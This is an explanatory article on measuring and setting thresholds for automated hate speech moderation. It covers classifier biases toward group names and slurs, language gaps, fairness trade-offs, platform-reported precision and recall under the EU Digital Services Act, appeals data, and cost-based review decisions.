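| Perspective | 42% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

Every service wrongly flagged a smaller share of the harmless posts in SBIC than in HateXplain, but missed a larger share of the hateful ones. Results for particular groups could be much worse than these totals. Another collection included 200 hateful and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

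Two of the researchers also reviewed about 2,000 errors by hand. Depending on the service, 6% to 27% of the false positives were neutral statements flagged because of a group's name. The reviewers thought another 2% to 13% were hateful, so some of the apparent errors came from mistakes in the labels.

On Twitch, a live-streaming platform, slurs had a similar effect. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, which streamers can use to filter their live chat. They sent more than 107,000 comments from four collections to private channels, with the filters for discrimination and slurs at their strictest setting. AutoMod caught only 22% of the hateful comments and wrongly blocked 16% of the harmless ones. When the researchers replaced the groups' names with slurs in 110 hateful comments that AutoMod had missed, it blocked all of them.

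Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words in an empowering context. To test whether AutoMod does too, Shukla and colleagues had GPT-4o write educational or empowering statements around 20 sensitive phrases. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the statements at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest. The test used only 20 phrases, but the results are so far above the overall rate of 16% that AutoMod clearly has trouble with such statements. People who discuss or reclaim words used against them are likely to write more of these statements than other users.

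### Is the cause the group or the test sentence?

Comparisons between groups are hard to interpret if the test sentences about each group differ. In a collection of texts written to fool classifiers, AutoMod's disability filter caught 44% of the hateful comments about disability, while its misogyny filter caught 26% of those about women. In the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), the disability filter caught 22% and the misogyny filter caught 27%. It's therefore unclear from either comparison whether AutoMod protects women better than disabled people.

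Researchers can avoid this problem by changing only the group's name in a sentence. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) combined the names of 125 groups with standard hostile, neutral and positive phrases to make more than 1.3 million sentences, then tested them on seven systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Perspective. The hostile sentences about Christians averaged 0.97 on Mistral's moderation service and 0.59 on Perspective. For 98 of the 125 groups, the systems' scores had a standard deviation above 0.2.

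Scores from different systems aren't comparable. OpenAI's moderation service appeared to flag sentences that scored above 0.40, and Mistral's those above 0.63, so OpenAI's would flag a sentence that scored 0.5 but Mistral's wouldn't. For the general-purpose language models, the score at which the verdict changed to "hate speech" also varied by group. With Mistral Large, it was about 0.4 for sentences about Christians and 0.5 for those about Asians.

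Some of the differences may also be deliberate. Hostile sentences averaged 0.82 when they were about sexual orientation and 0.50 when they were about interest groups such as animal rights activists, whom hate speech rules usually don't protect. Fasching and Lelkes treated positive sentences about Ku Klux Klan members as harmless, so they counted it as a false positive when Mistral's service scored these above 0.99. But a platform might well want to remove praise for the Klan.

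Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, compared wrong decisions instead of scores. They took 421 templates from HateCheck, 325 hateful and 96 harmless, and filled in each one with seven groups in turn: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. In September 2026 they gave the sentences to four language models from Chinese companies. For each group, they calculated how far its error rate exceeded the average for the other six groups on the same templates.

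All four models scored an average of at least 95% across hateful and harmless sentences. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash, 1.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash, and too small to distinguish from zero for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

The models' explanations suggest a reason. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. Its explanations differed in this way for 22 of the 30 templates examined. Adding a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic reduced the gap only from 8.3 to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance.

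Some of these verdicts are debatable. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a person, while "that trans person" draws attention to a protected characteristic, so changing the group can change what a threat seems to be about. That defence is weaker for sentences such as "Women are just so sickening", which Hy4 also missed.

The gaps in false positives mostly disappeared when the groups were compared on identical templates. GLM had wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless HateCheck sentences about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. But 8 of those 13 errors involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On identical templates, the gap was 3.6 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 7.8). Even that could be chance, because Wang and Song compared seven groups across four models, and one or two of 28 such intervals would be expected to exclude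 zero even if there were no real gaps.

A high false positive rate for one group may only mean that the test set contains harder sentences about it, which complicates earlier claims of bias. Hartmann and colleagues recognised this weakness in their own group comparisons and also ran a swap test. In that test, most terms for minorities still raised the services' scores compared with terms for dominant groups. The effect was strongest for LGBTQIA+ people, while terms for Latino people usually scored lower than "White".

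Both studies could be right. Hartmann and colleagues tested older services and measured scores, which can rise without crossing a threshold. They also compared minorities with majorities, while Wang and Song's seven groups don't include white or straight people. A model that wrongly flagged sentences about all seven groups at the same high rate would show no gap in that test.

If Black users write more posts with reclaimed slurs, a classifier that misreads those words will wrongly flag more of those users' posts, even if it treats every group's name the same way. A swap test can show whether a group's name causes errors, but measuring how often each group's posts are wrongly flagged requires a sample of what its members write.

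Small samples can also make error rates appear to differ between groups when the true rates are the same. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten groups with 100 test posts each and the same true error rate of 10%. The measured error rates of the best and worst groups differed by 9.2 percentage points on average. In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of video moderation, an 8-point gap in false positive rates between language groups came from 2 errors on 12 harmless items in one group and 4 errors on 46 in the other. The gap was not statistically significant.

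### Gaps between languages

Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for an online safety company, tested five open systems on HateCheck and its multilingual version. They measured how often each system flagged harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, and how often it missed implicit hate, which contains no slurs or profanity. These are the results in four of the 11 languages for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a model designed to check requests to chatbots:

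| | Harmless sentences flagged | Implicit hate missed | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 0.84 |
| German | 31% | 16% | 0.78 |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 0.59 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 0.54 |

The model could barely tell hateful sentences from harmless ones in Hindi, where its area under the ROC curve was close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The sentences were clear to people, since individual native speakers averaged 92% accuracy across the two kinds. Hindi would still rank as the best served of these languages in an audit that reported only false positives.

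Larger models didn't solve this problem. The average area for the other nine languages rose from 0.65 for a small version of Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the larger one, but it hardly changed for Arabic or Hindi. The gap between the best- and worst-served languages therefore widened as the models improved.

### Why the rates can't all be equal

A platform might want flags to be equally reliable for every group, and also want each group to have the same false positive rate and recall. If hate speech is more common in posts about one group than in posts about another, no useful classifier can meet all these goals unless it makes no wrong flags at all. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed this by rearranging the formula for precision. With prevalence π, recall R and false positive rate F,

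F = π / (1 − π) × (1 − precision) / precision × R.

If precision and recall are the same for two groups but prevalence differs, their false positive rates must differ too. Take 10,000 posts about each of two groups, with 80% precision and 80% recall for both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 1% | 5% |
| Hateful posts | 100 | 500 |
| Hateful posts flagged | 80 | 400 |
| Harmless posts | 9,900 | 9,500 |
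| Harmless posts flagged | 20 | 100 |
| False positive rate | 0.20% | 1.05% |

A harmless post about group B is about five times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one about group A. If a better classifier cut group B's false positive rate to 0.20% and kept the group's recall at 80%, it would wrongly flag only about 19 harmless posts about group B. Precision for group B would then be about 95%, so flags on posts about group B would be more reliable than flags on posts about group A.

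Chouldechova was studying COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who didn't reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. The program's developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims could be true because the groups had different reoffending rates, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants in the data.

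Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, found a similar conflict that doesn't depend on a threshold. Applied to hate speech, their result means that if a score is calibrated for each group but imperfect, and hate speech is more prevalent in one group than the other, the two groups can't have both the same average score for harmless posts and the same average score for hateful posts.

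These results don't justify every gap between groups. In Wang and Song's test, each group had the same number of hateful and harmless sentences, so differences in prevalence can't explain why models missed more hate against women. Measured prevalence can also be wrong. If annotators mistake a dialect for abuse, hate speech will seem more common among its speakers than it is, and a high false positive rate may look unavoidable. Even when prevalence does differ, a better classifier can reduce errors for both groups.

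### Should each group or language have its own threshold?

A platform can set different thresholds for different groups, languages or places, as Meta did for some regions in 2023. This makes most sense when the same score means different things from one to another. One classifier that Sabadin and colleagues tested typically gave harmless sentences a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so even a shared threshold of 0.5 treated speakers of the two languages differently. At that threshold, the classifier missed 54% of the implicit hate in French and 25% in Portuguese, but wrongly flagged 42% of the harmless sentences in French and 58% in Portuguese.

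Separate thresholds can equalise error rates between groups, but they can also make one group's flags less accurate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with two groups whose scores are both calibrated. At a threshold of 0.50, the false positive rate is 26.7% for group A and 9.3% for group B, and the false negative rate is 28.2% for A and 52.6% for B. Lowering group B's threshold to 0.30 changes its false positive rate to 26.9% and its false negative rate to 26.6%, close to group A's rates. It also nearly triples the number of wrong flags in group B and reduces precision there from 68.5% to about 54%, while group A's precision stays at 73.1%. People in group B might reasonably prefer the old threshold if they worry more about losing their own posts than about seeing hateful ones.

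When scores are calibrated, using separate thresholds also means that the platform treats equally likely hateful posts differently. In the example, it would flag a post with a 40% chance of being hateful if the post belonged to group B, but not if it belonged to group A.

Equal false positive rates may not be a good goal. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that a group's rate can fall without helping the people whose posts are wrongly removed. If members of a group started posting thousands of birthday greetings that no classifier would flag, their false positive rate would drop, but the platform would still remove the same harmless posts as before. Making a classifier less accurate can also lower a group's false positive rate.

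Separate thresholds also can't fix a classifier that ranks a group's posts badly. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, set a separate threshold for each group mentioned in a collection of news comments. The error rate for comments mentioning white people had been 19.9 percentage points higher than for comments mentioning no group, and separate thresholds reduced the gap only to 19.7 points. For comments mentioning Muslims, the gap grew from 9.3 to 11.2 points.

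Poor ranking seems a more likely explanation than Surana's, which is that a small number of harmless comments received extremely high scores. Only 0.5% of the harmless comments mentioning white people scored above 0.9, and the area under the ROC curve was 0.76 for comments mentioning white people, compared with 0.94 overall. The samples were also small, with 276 test comments mentioning white people and 247 mentioning Muslims.

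Setting different thresholds for different languages is easier to justify than setting them by the author's identity. Software can usually identify a post's language, but to set different thresholds for Black and white users, a platform would have to ask their race or guess it. Guessing from dialect would be unreliable, because many African Americans don't write in African American English. For Hindi written in Latin letters, though, a new threshold would mostly replace missed hate speech with wrong flags. People who write that way need a better classifier or more reviewers who can read their posts.

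## How can error rates be measured on a live platform?

A platform can measure both kinds of error by having people check random samples of its decisions, but it needs a much larger sample to estimate missed hate speech than wrong removals. Checking a small share of removed posts shows how common wrong removals are. Missed hate speech is scattered among all the posts the platform left up, very few of which are hateful.

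### Two samples

Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts as hate speech in a month and leaves up 50 million. It draws 1,000 of the removed posts at random and mixes them with other posts, so that reviewers don't simply defer to the original decision. The reviewers judge 970 of the 1,000 hateful, which gives an estimated precision of 97%. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* posts, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

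p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

or 95.9% to 98.1% here. At 100 posts an hour, one reviewer could read the sample in ten hours. X's *DSA Transparency Report* describes a similar check before launch, in which people confirm that an automated rule is precise enough.

The platform also draws 100,000 of the posts it left up, and reviewers find 200 hateful ones. That is 0.2%, with a confidence interval of 0.17% to 0.23%. Among 50 million posts, it corresponds to about 100,000 misses, and the interval runs from 86,000 to 114,000. Together the two samples give an estimated confusion matrix:

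| | Removed | Left up |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 97,000 | 100,000 |
| Not hateful | 3,000 | 49,900,000 |

Recall is 97,000 / 197,000, or about 49%, with a range of 46% to 53% because the number of misses is uncertain. The false positive rate is only 0.006% because the platform left up so many harmless posts.

Reading the 100,000 posts in the second sample takes 1,000 hours instead of ten, but a much smaller sample would make the estimate of recall too imprecise to be of much use. If reviewers read 1,000 of the posts left up and found two hateful ones, the confidence interval for the share that are hateful would run from 0.02% to 0.7%, and recall could be anywhere from 21% to 89%. Separate figures for each language would have the same problem even with the large sample, since a language with 1% of the posts would contribute only 1,000 of the 100,000.

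Classifier scores can reduce the number of posts the platform needs to sample. If half of the misses were in the top 3.2% of scores, as in Tonneau and colleagues' data, the platform could sample that slice more heavily and give each post from it less weight in the estimate. It would need about 67,000 posts instead of 100,000 for the same margin of error. The saving is modest because the other half of the misses are scattered among the remaining 96.8% of posts. Skipping low-scoring posts would save more time, but the estimate would leave out the hateful posts that the classifier most confidently labelled as not hateful.

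The confidence interval accounts for random sampling error but not for reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers wrongly labelled 0.1% of harmless posts as hateful, about 100 of the 200 apparent misses could be harmless. A second reading of those 200 posts would catch most of these mistakes with little work, but finding the hateful posts that the first reviewers overlooked would require rereading the other 99,800.

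The platform also has to decide whether to sample posts or views. A random sample of posts counts a miss that nobody saw the same as one that a million people saw, whereas a random sample of views measures how often people encounter hate speech. Timing also matters, because a sample taken a few minutes after posting includes hate speech that the platform will soon remove, while one taken months later leaves out posts that users have deleted.

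### Can a classifier do the counting?

Researchers often use a classifier to count hate speech because reading so many posts is slow, but their counts include the classifier's errors. For *Evaluation in Online Safety* (2024), the UK communications regulator Ofcom tested two classifiers on posts from the HateXplain dataset. Perspective, an off-the-shelf classifier, had 79% precision but only 13% recall. A model trained on similar posts from the same dataset had 78% precision and 78% recall.

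Hartmann and colleagues measured a recall of 79% for Perspective on the same collection. Different thresholds, or different ways of grouping the collection's three labels, could explain such a large gap. A recall figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also states the threshold and the definition of a hateful post.

Ofcom's review focused on research into whether measures such as warnings and bans reduce hate speech. In the studies it covered, none of the researchers who used an off-the-shelf classifier had checked how well it worked on their own data. Without that check, researchers can find a decline in hate speech that didn't happen. Communities that promote eating disorders, for example, changed their wording to get around Instagram's moderation. If people posting hate speech did the same after a ban, a classifier could detect fewer hateful posts even though they were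 just as common.

Ofcom advises researchers to have people label a small sample and report the classifier's precision and recall on it. A small sample works for a collection rich in hate speech, but not for ordinary traffic, where hateful posts are so rare that the sample would contain too few of them.

A researcher who knows a classifier's recall *R* and false positive rate *F* can correct its count:

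true share = (flagged share − F) / (R − F).

Suppose 0.2% of posts are hateful, and a classifier has 90% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate. It flags 0.68% of posts, and the formula corrects this to 0.2%. But if the researcher thinks the false positive rate is 0.4%, the corrected estimate is 0.31%, which is more than 50% too high. A platform that used an AI model to label its sample would have the same problem, so it would still need people to measure the model's errors very accurately.

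### What do published accuracy figures measure?

A system with high precision can have almost any recall. If a system removes 100 posts, 97 of them correctly, and leaves up 10,000 hateful ones, its precision is 97% and its recall is 97 / 10,097, or about 1%.

TikTok's headline accuracy figure measures precision. According to Social Media Today, the company said that in the second half of 2025, people or further checks had "confirmed as correct" 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the EU. Its automated systems acted on 93.8% of all the violating content without human review. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reported that TikTok removed about 112 million items in that period. If both percentages apply to those removals, about 2.5 million of the automated ones were wrong.

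For the first half of 2025, TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% and 27.8 million removals. The rate was lower in the second half, but TikTok's systems may not have got worse. Removals had quadrupled, so the content probably differed, and TikTok may have changed how it counted errors. TikTok (2023) considered the outcomes of users' appeals the relevant measure of its automated removals. That measure leaves out wrong removals that nobody appeals, so switching to checks of random samples could lower the accuracy rate even if the classifier stayed the same.

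Social Media Today's summary of TikTok's report for the first half of 2026 puts removals at about 104 million, 94.1% of them automated, but gives no accuracy figure.

The EU's Digital Services Act now requires the largest online platforms to publish recall as well. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the first standardised figures, for the second half of 2025, in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. These figures cover automated moderation of all kinds of content, not just hate speech. The last column below is calculated from the other three.

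| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of tested items that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
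| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Over 100% (impossible) |

The calculation works because accuracy *A*, precision *P* and recall *R* together determine how common violations were in the test. For every violating item, a system makes on average 1 − R misses and R(1 − P) / P wrong flags. These errors have to add up to the share of items that the system got wrong, 1 − A, so

share of violating items = (1 − A) / ((1 − R) + R(1 − P) / P).

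For TikTok this is 0.082 / 0.085, or about 96%. Far fewer than 96% of ordinary TikTok posts break the rules, so if all three figures come from one set of items, TikTok must have tested its systems mostly on content it had already found to be violating. TikTok's reported recall also exactly matches the 93.8% of violating content that its automated systems acted on without human review. Most likely, TikTok divided its automated removals by all the violations it found, leaving out those that nobody found. Recall calculated this way measures the share of removals made by software, but not how much violating content the software misses.

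Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of items. YouTube's recall of 0.15% is also hard to believe. YouTube reported taking nearly 30 million actions on its own initiative against user content. If software had made even half of those decisions while catching only 0.15% of violations, users in the EU would have posted more than eight billion violating items in six months. Whatever YouTube measured, its 98.9% accuracy is no better than that of a program that flags nothing, since only about 1% of the tested items broke the rules.

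Facebook's and Instagram's figures are at least consistent with a test on ordinary traffic. A company that searches for its misses will tend to report lower recall than one that counts only the violations it already knows about, so their lower recall doesn't show that Meta's classifiers miss more than TikTok's or X's. Precision also depends on how it is defined. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* gives worldwide precision for all removals as more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram, below the EU figures for automated moderation.

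Platforms using the EU template are asked to give these figures for each of the 24 official languages, but only Facebook and Instagram did so for all of them. X covered seven languages. Trujillo and colleagues say in one passage that LinkedIn covered 22, but in another that it reported by country. TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat reported by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat explained that it generally doesn't track the language of its content. Figures by country can't show whether a classifier works worse in a minority language, because they combine results for that language with results for the majority language.

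### Why disputed posts can't give an error rate

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* provides an outside check on individual decisions. The Centre is an independent body that reviews disputes between users and social media platforms in the EU, although its decisions aren't binding. Between April 2025 and March 2026, it reviewed 1,433 decisions to leave up content that someone had reported as hate speech. It overturned 1,006 of them (70%), finding that the content broke the platform's own rules. The overturn rate was 83% for TikTok, 74% for Instagram, 61% for Facebook and 58% for YouTube.

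These figures are shares of disputed decisions, whereas a false negative rate is a share of all hateful posts. If people dispute 1,000 decisions to leave posts up and the Centre overturns 700, the overturn rate is 70% whether the platform's other posts include no hateful posts or a million.

People usually dispute decisions they think are wrong, and some do so systematically. Three organisations that focus on hate speech submitted more than 1,000 of the cases the Centre reviewed about content left up. The Centre overturned 64% of the disputed decisions from a Polish group and 84% of those from a Slovak one. Another organisation submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram around a single football match, and the Centre overturned all 20 it had reviewed. TikTok's higher overturn rate may therefore reflect who submitted the disputes rather than how much hate speech TikTok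 misses.

The Centre also reviewed 77 decisions to remove posts as hate speech and overturned 35 of them, or 45%. The gap between this and the 70% doesn't show that platforms wrongly leave posts up more often than they wrongly remove them. Different people submit the two kinds of dispute, and many removal cases are missing from the figures. In about two-thirds of its decisions on removed content of all kinds, the Centre never received the content, so it ruled for the user by default and left the case out of these rates. If platforms were more willing to send content in cases they expected to win, the 45% would be too low.

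The 1,006 overturned decisions give a minimum number of misses for anyone who accepts Appeals Centre Europe's judgments. The platforms often don't seem to accept them, since the Centre knows of only a handful of the three organisations' cases in which a platform carried out its decision.

User reports can help estimate the total amount of hate speech if another method has searched the same posts. Suppose users report 500 hateful posts, a classifier finds 1,000, and 100 are on both lists. The classifier found one in five of the posts users reported. If it also finds one in five of all hateful posts, there are about 5,000 in total. This assumes that the two methods find posts independently, but blatant hate speech is probably easier for both users and software to spot. That would make the true total higher than 5,000 and the classifier's recall lower than 20%.

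The European Union's monitoring exercise also relied on reports. Organisations with expertise in illegal hate speech reported posts to platforms that had signed a code of conduct, as a form of mystery shopping. The results, published in April 2026, draw on 3,356 notices from 41 organisations in 24 EU countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published X's assessment under code of conduct*. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube received notices between early November and mid-December 2025.

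The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) concludes that the platforms kept their commitment to review most notices within 24 hours. This doesn't show how accurate the reviews were, because a platform could also meet that target by quickly rejecting every notice.

All the platforms except X disputed a "significant share" of the cases or classified them as errors, but the Commission's announcement doesn't give a figure. Many of the errors seem to have come from organisations using the wrong reporting channel, which is unrelated to whether the posts were hateful. The disputed cases are more relevant, but the exercise applied national criminal law, so a platform might agree that a post broke its own rules and still dispute that it was illegal. Nobody can calculate a false negative rate from the notices, even after settling every dispute, because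 the organisations chose which posts to report.

### What an outside auditor would need

An auditor would need to draw random samples of removed posts and of posts left up, or at least verify how the platform drew them. Otherwise the platform could test itself on violations it had already found, as TikTok seems to have done for its recall figure. The auditor would also need to see the posts, including deleted ones, along with any images and surrounding conversation that affect their meaning.

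The EU's public database of moderation decisions can't be used to measure error rates, even for removals. The eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied submitted 630 million records for the second half of 2025, but the records contain only metadata, so nobody can use them to find a removed post and check whether the decision was right. The totals are also unreliable. YouTube reported taking nearly 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative, but only about 170,000 of them appear in the database.

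To turn samples into error rates, the auditor needs reliable counts of posts in each language, including posts the platform blocked before anyone saw them. The records should show whether software or a person made each decision, since a platform could otherwise credit its classifier with corrections that reviewers made. The classifier's scores would let the auditor work out error rates at other thresholds. A log of threshold changes would keep the auditor from averaging results from before and after a change.

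Several reviewers should then judge each post under the rules in force when the platform made its decision. Publishing how often they agreed would let readers see how much of the measured error comes from clear mistakes and how much from posts people disagree about.

A large platform can afford all this. A sample of 100,000 posts left up in each of the 24 official EU languages would total 2.4 million posts. At 100 posts an hour, reading them would take 24,000 hours, or about 13 people working full time for a year. Having three reviewers read each post would require about 40 people, and long videos would take more time. TikTok has 3,738 moderators for the EU, according to Social Media Today.

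Access is a bigger obstacle than cost. Large platforms already undergo yearly independent audits in the EU, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a public library that makes the resulting documents searchable. But a reader of an audit report can't recheck the posts behind it. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access even to public data (EU Reporter, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Public data can help researchers find missed hate speech, but they need internal data to check wrong removals, because the removed posts are no longer public. EU law offers internal data only to researchers vetted by national regulators (European Commission, *How the Digital Services Act enhances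 transparency online*).

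## How does the cost of each error determine the threshold?

A platform that can say how bad a wrong removal is compared with a missed hateful post can calculate its threshold. Suppose a post has a probability *p* of being hateful. Removing it does harm only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of removal is (1 − p) × cFP, where cFP is the cost of a false positive. Leaving it up does harm only if it is hateful, so the expected cost of leaving it up is p × cFN, where cFN is the cost of a false negative. Removal costs less when

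p > cFP / (cFP + cFN).

If a wrong removal is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. If the two are equally bad, it is 0.5, and if a miss is three times as bad as a wrong removal, it is 0.25. Only the ratio matters, so the platform doesn't have to measure how bad either error is on its own. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general form of this rule and notes that a cost can be money, wasted time or the severity of an illness.

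Elkan's version also allows correct decisions to have costs or benefits. cFP is then the cost of wrongly removing a harmless post minus the cost of correctly leaving it up, and cFN is the cost of missing a hateful post minus the cost of correctly removing it. All four values must be measured from the same baseline. If a platform sets the cost of a miss at 3 because of the harm to the people attacked, then also credits each correct removal with 3 for preventing that harm, it counts the harm twice and its threshold falls from 0.25 to 0.14. Elkan found a similar mistake in the cost table published with a well-known set of loan applications. The table listed a loss for refusing a good customer and no cost for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash is the same in both cases.

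### Why the scores need to be calibrated

The rule compares the threshold with a probability, so it works on a classifier's scores only if they are calibrated. The thousand invented posts from the first section show what happens otherwise. These are the total costs of the errors at each threshold, counting the cheaper error as 1:

| Cost of a wrong removal : cost of a miss | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
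|---|---|---|---|
| 4:1 | 548 | 200 | 81 |
| 1:1 | 143 | 65 | 54 |
| 1:3 | 159 | 105 | 144 |

When both errors have equal costs, the formula gives a threshold of 0.5, but a threshold of 0.8 results in a lower total cost. Only 41% of the posts that score between 0.5 and 0.8 are hateful, so removing them does more harm than leaving them up. When a false negative costs three times as much as a false positive, the formula gives 0.25, but 0.5 results in a lower total cost than 0.3 because only 12% of the posts that score between 0.3 and 0.5 are hateful.

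A platform can correct poorly calibrated scores by replacing each one with the share of similarly scored labelled posts that are hateful. It could also try many thresholds on labelled posts and keep the one whose errors do the least total harm. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) notes that choosing the best threshold for a poorly calibrated model amounts to recalibrating it.

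Calibration on a test set doesn't carry over to real traffic if hate speech is rarer there. Elkan proved that when only the prevalence changes, the odds that a given post is hateful change in proportion to the overall odds. If a classifier is calibrated on a test set in which 42% of posts are hateful, like the Indonesian one described earlier, a post it scores at 0.8 has only a 1.6% chance of being hateful in traffic with 0.29% prevalence. For the chance to be 80%, the post would have to score 0.999. This calculation assumes that hateful and harmless posts look the same in the test set as on the platform, which is often untrue.

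A cost formula can also give the wrong threshold if it leaves out prevalence. In *Classification Model of Emotional Tone in Hate Speech*, Escobar Díaz, Rivadeneira and colleagues (2026) choose the threshold that minimises the cost of a miss times the false negative rate plus the cost of a wrong flag times the false positive rate. Half of the posts in their data are hateful, so this gives the same threshold as multiplying the number of each error by its cost. At 0.29% prevalence, there are 344 harmless posts for each hateful one, so the formula would give a miss 344 times as much weight relative to a wrong flag as the stated costs imply.

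### Severity, reach and sanction

A single cost ratio won't suit every post. If a wrong removal costs 4 and missing an ordinary hateful post costs 1, the threshold is 0.8. If missing a call for violence costs 16, the threshold for suspected calls for violence falls to 0.2.

A post's reach should change the threshold only if it affects the cost of one error more than the other. A hateful post does more harm if a million people see it, but wrongly removing a harmless post that a million people would have seen also does more harm. If both costs rise in proportion to views, their ratio and the threshold stay the same. But the harm to someone threatened by name, for example, might depend little on how many strangers read the threat.

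The cost of a false positive depends on what the platform does to the post. Suppose that deleting a harmless post costs 4, while moving it down people's feeds costs 1. Leaving a hateful post alone costs 1, and moving it down reduces that cost to 0.4. If *p* is the probability that a post is hateful, the expected cost is *p* for leaving it alone, (1 − *p*) + 0.4*p* for moving it down, and 4(1 − *p*) for deleting it. The platform should leave posts alone when *p* is below 0.625, move them down when it is between 0.625 and about 0.88, and delete them when it is higher.

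People support some sanctions more than others. *User Attitudes to Content Moderation in Web Search* (2023) found that 85% of survey respondents supported informing users that a result might be offensive, while 8% opposed it. Only 54% supported reducing the reach of offensive results, and 32% were opposed. The survey covered offensive content in general, so it is weak evidence for how to weigh errors in hate speech detection, but it suggests that the threshold for warning labels could be lower than the one for hiding posts.

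### When to ask a person

A platform can also pay for a human review. Suppose a wrong removal costs 4, a miss costs 1, a review costs 0.3, and reviewers always decide correctly. A review then costs less than leaving the post up if *p* is above 0.30, and less than removing it if 4(1 − *p*) is above 0.3, or *p* is below 0.925. The platform should leave up posts with *p* below 0.30, remove those with *p* above 0.925 and send the rest to reviewers. In general, if a review costs *r*, a miss costs cFN and a wrong removal costs cFP, the platform should review posts with *p* between *r* / cFN and 1 − *r* / cFP.

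Of the thousand posts, this rule would send the 125 that score above 0.5 to reviewers, because 86% of the posts in the top band and 41% of those in the next are hateful. The reviews would cost 37.5 and the 20 remaining misses would cost 20, for a total of 57.5. Without review, the lowest total cost at any threshold is 81.

Reach matters much more for the decision to review than it did for the threshold, because a review costs about the same however many people see the post. If a post has ten times the usual audience and both errors cost ten times as much, review is worthwhile at any probability from 0.03 to 0.9925. If it has a tenth of the usual audience and the errors cost a tenth as much, review is never worthwhile. *QUEST* (2021), a simulation of moderation queues, similarly chose posts for review by their type, views and classifier scores.

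Twitter doesn't seem to have worked this way in 2022. In a sample weighted towards tweets with more engagement, Tonneau and colleagues found that hateful tweets with more likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes were, if anything, less likely to disappear.

Reviewers also make mistakes, which makes review less valuable. If they wrongly remove 5% of harmless posts and miss 20% of hateful ones, then at the same costs these mistakes raise the expected cost of each review by 0.2, to 0.5, and the range for review shrinks to between 0.50 and 0.875. In practice the range may shrink further, because people often disagree about the posts that are hard to classify automatically.

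### What if there are too few reviewers?

In the second quarter of 2023, Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month. With so few reviewers, a platform can't send them every post in the range. It should send the posts for which review would reduce the cost of errors the most, compared with the best automatic decision.

At a ratio of 4:1, those are the posts closest to 0.8, where the expected cost of the best automatic decision is highest. If the platform could review only 64 of the thousand posts, it should choose the 64 that score above 0.8. Each review would reduce the expected cost by about 0.26, compared with 0.11 for a post in the next band. A platform that always sent reviewers the posts closest to 0.5 would treat the two errors as equally bad.

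*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) proposes testing classifiers together with a limited number of human reviews, since a classifier's accuracy alone doesn't show how well it uses reviewers' time. It also suggests that if only moderators can remove posts, a platform might send them a mix of high-scoring posts and posts with uncertain predictions. Otherwise, obvious hate speech would stay up because nobody had reviewed it.

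Fixed review thresholds also work badly when the workload changes. After a terrorist attack, for example, the number of borderline posts may jump while the number of reviewers stays the same, so hateful posts keep doing harm while they wait in the queue. On a quiet day, the same thresholds leave reviewers idle when they could be checking less doubtful posts.

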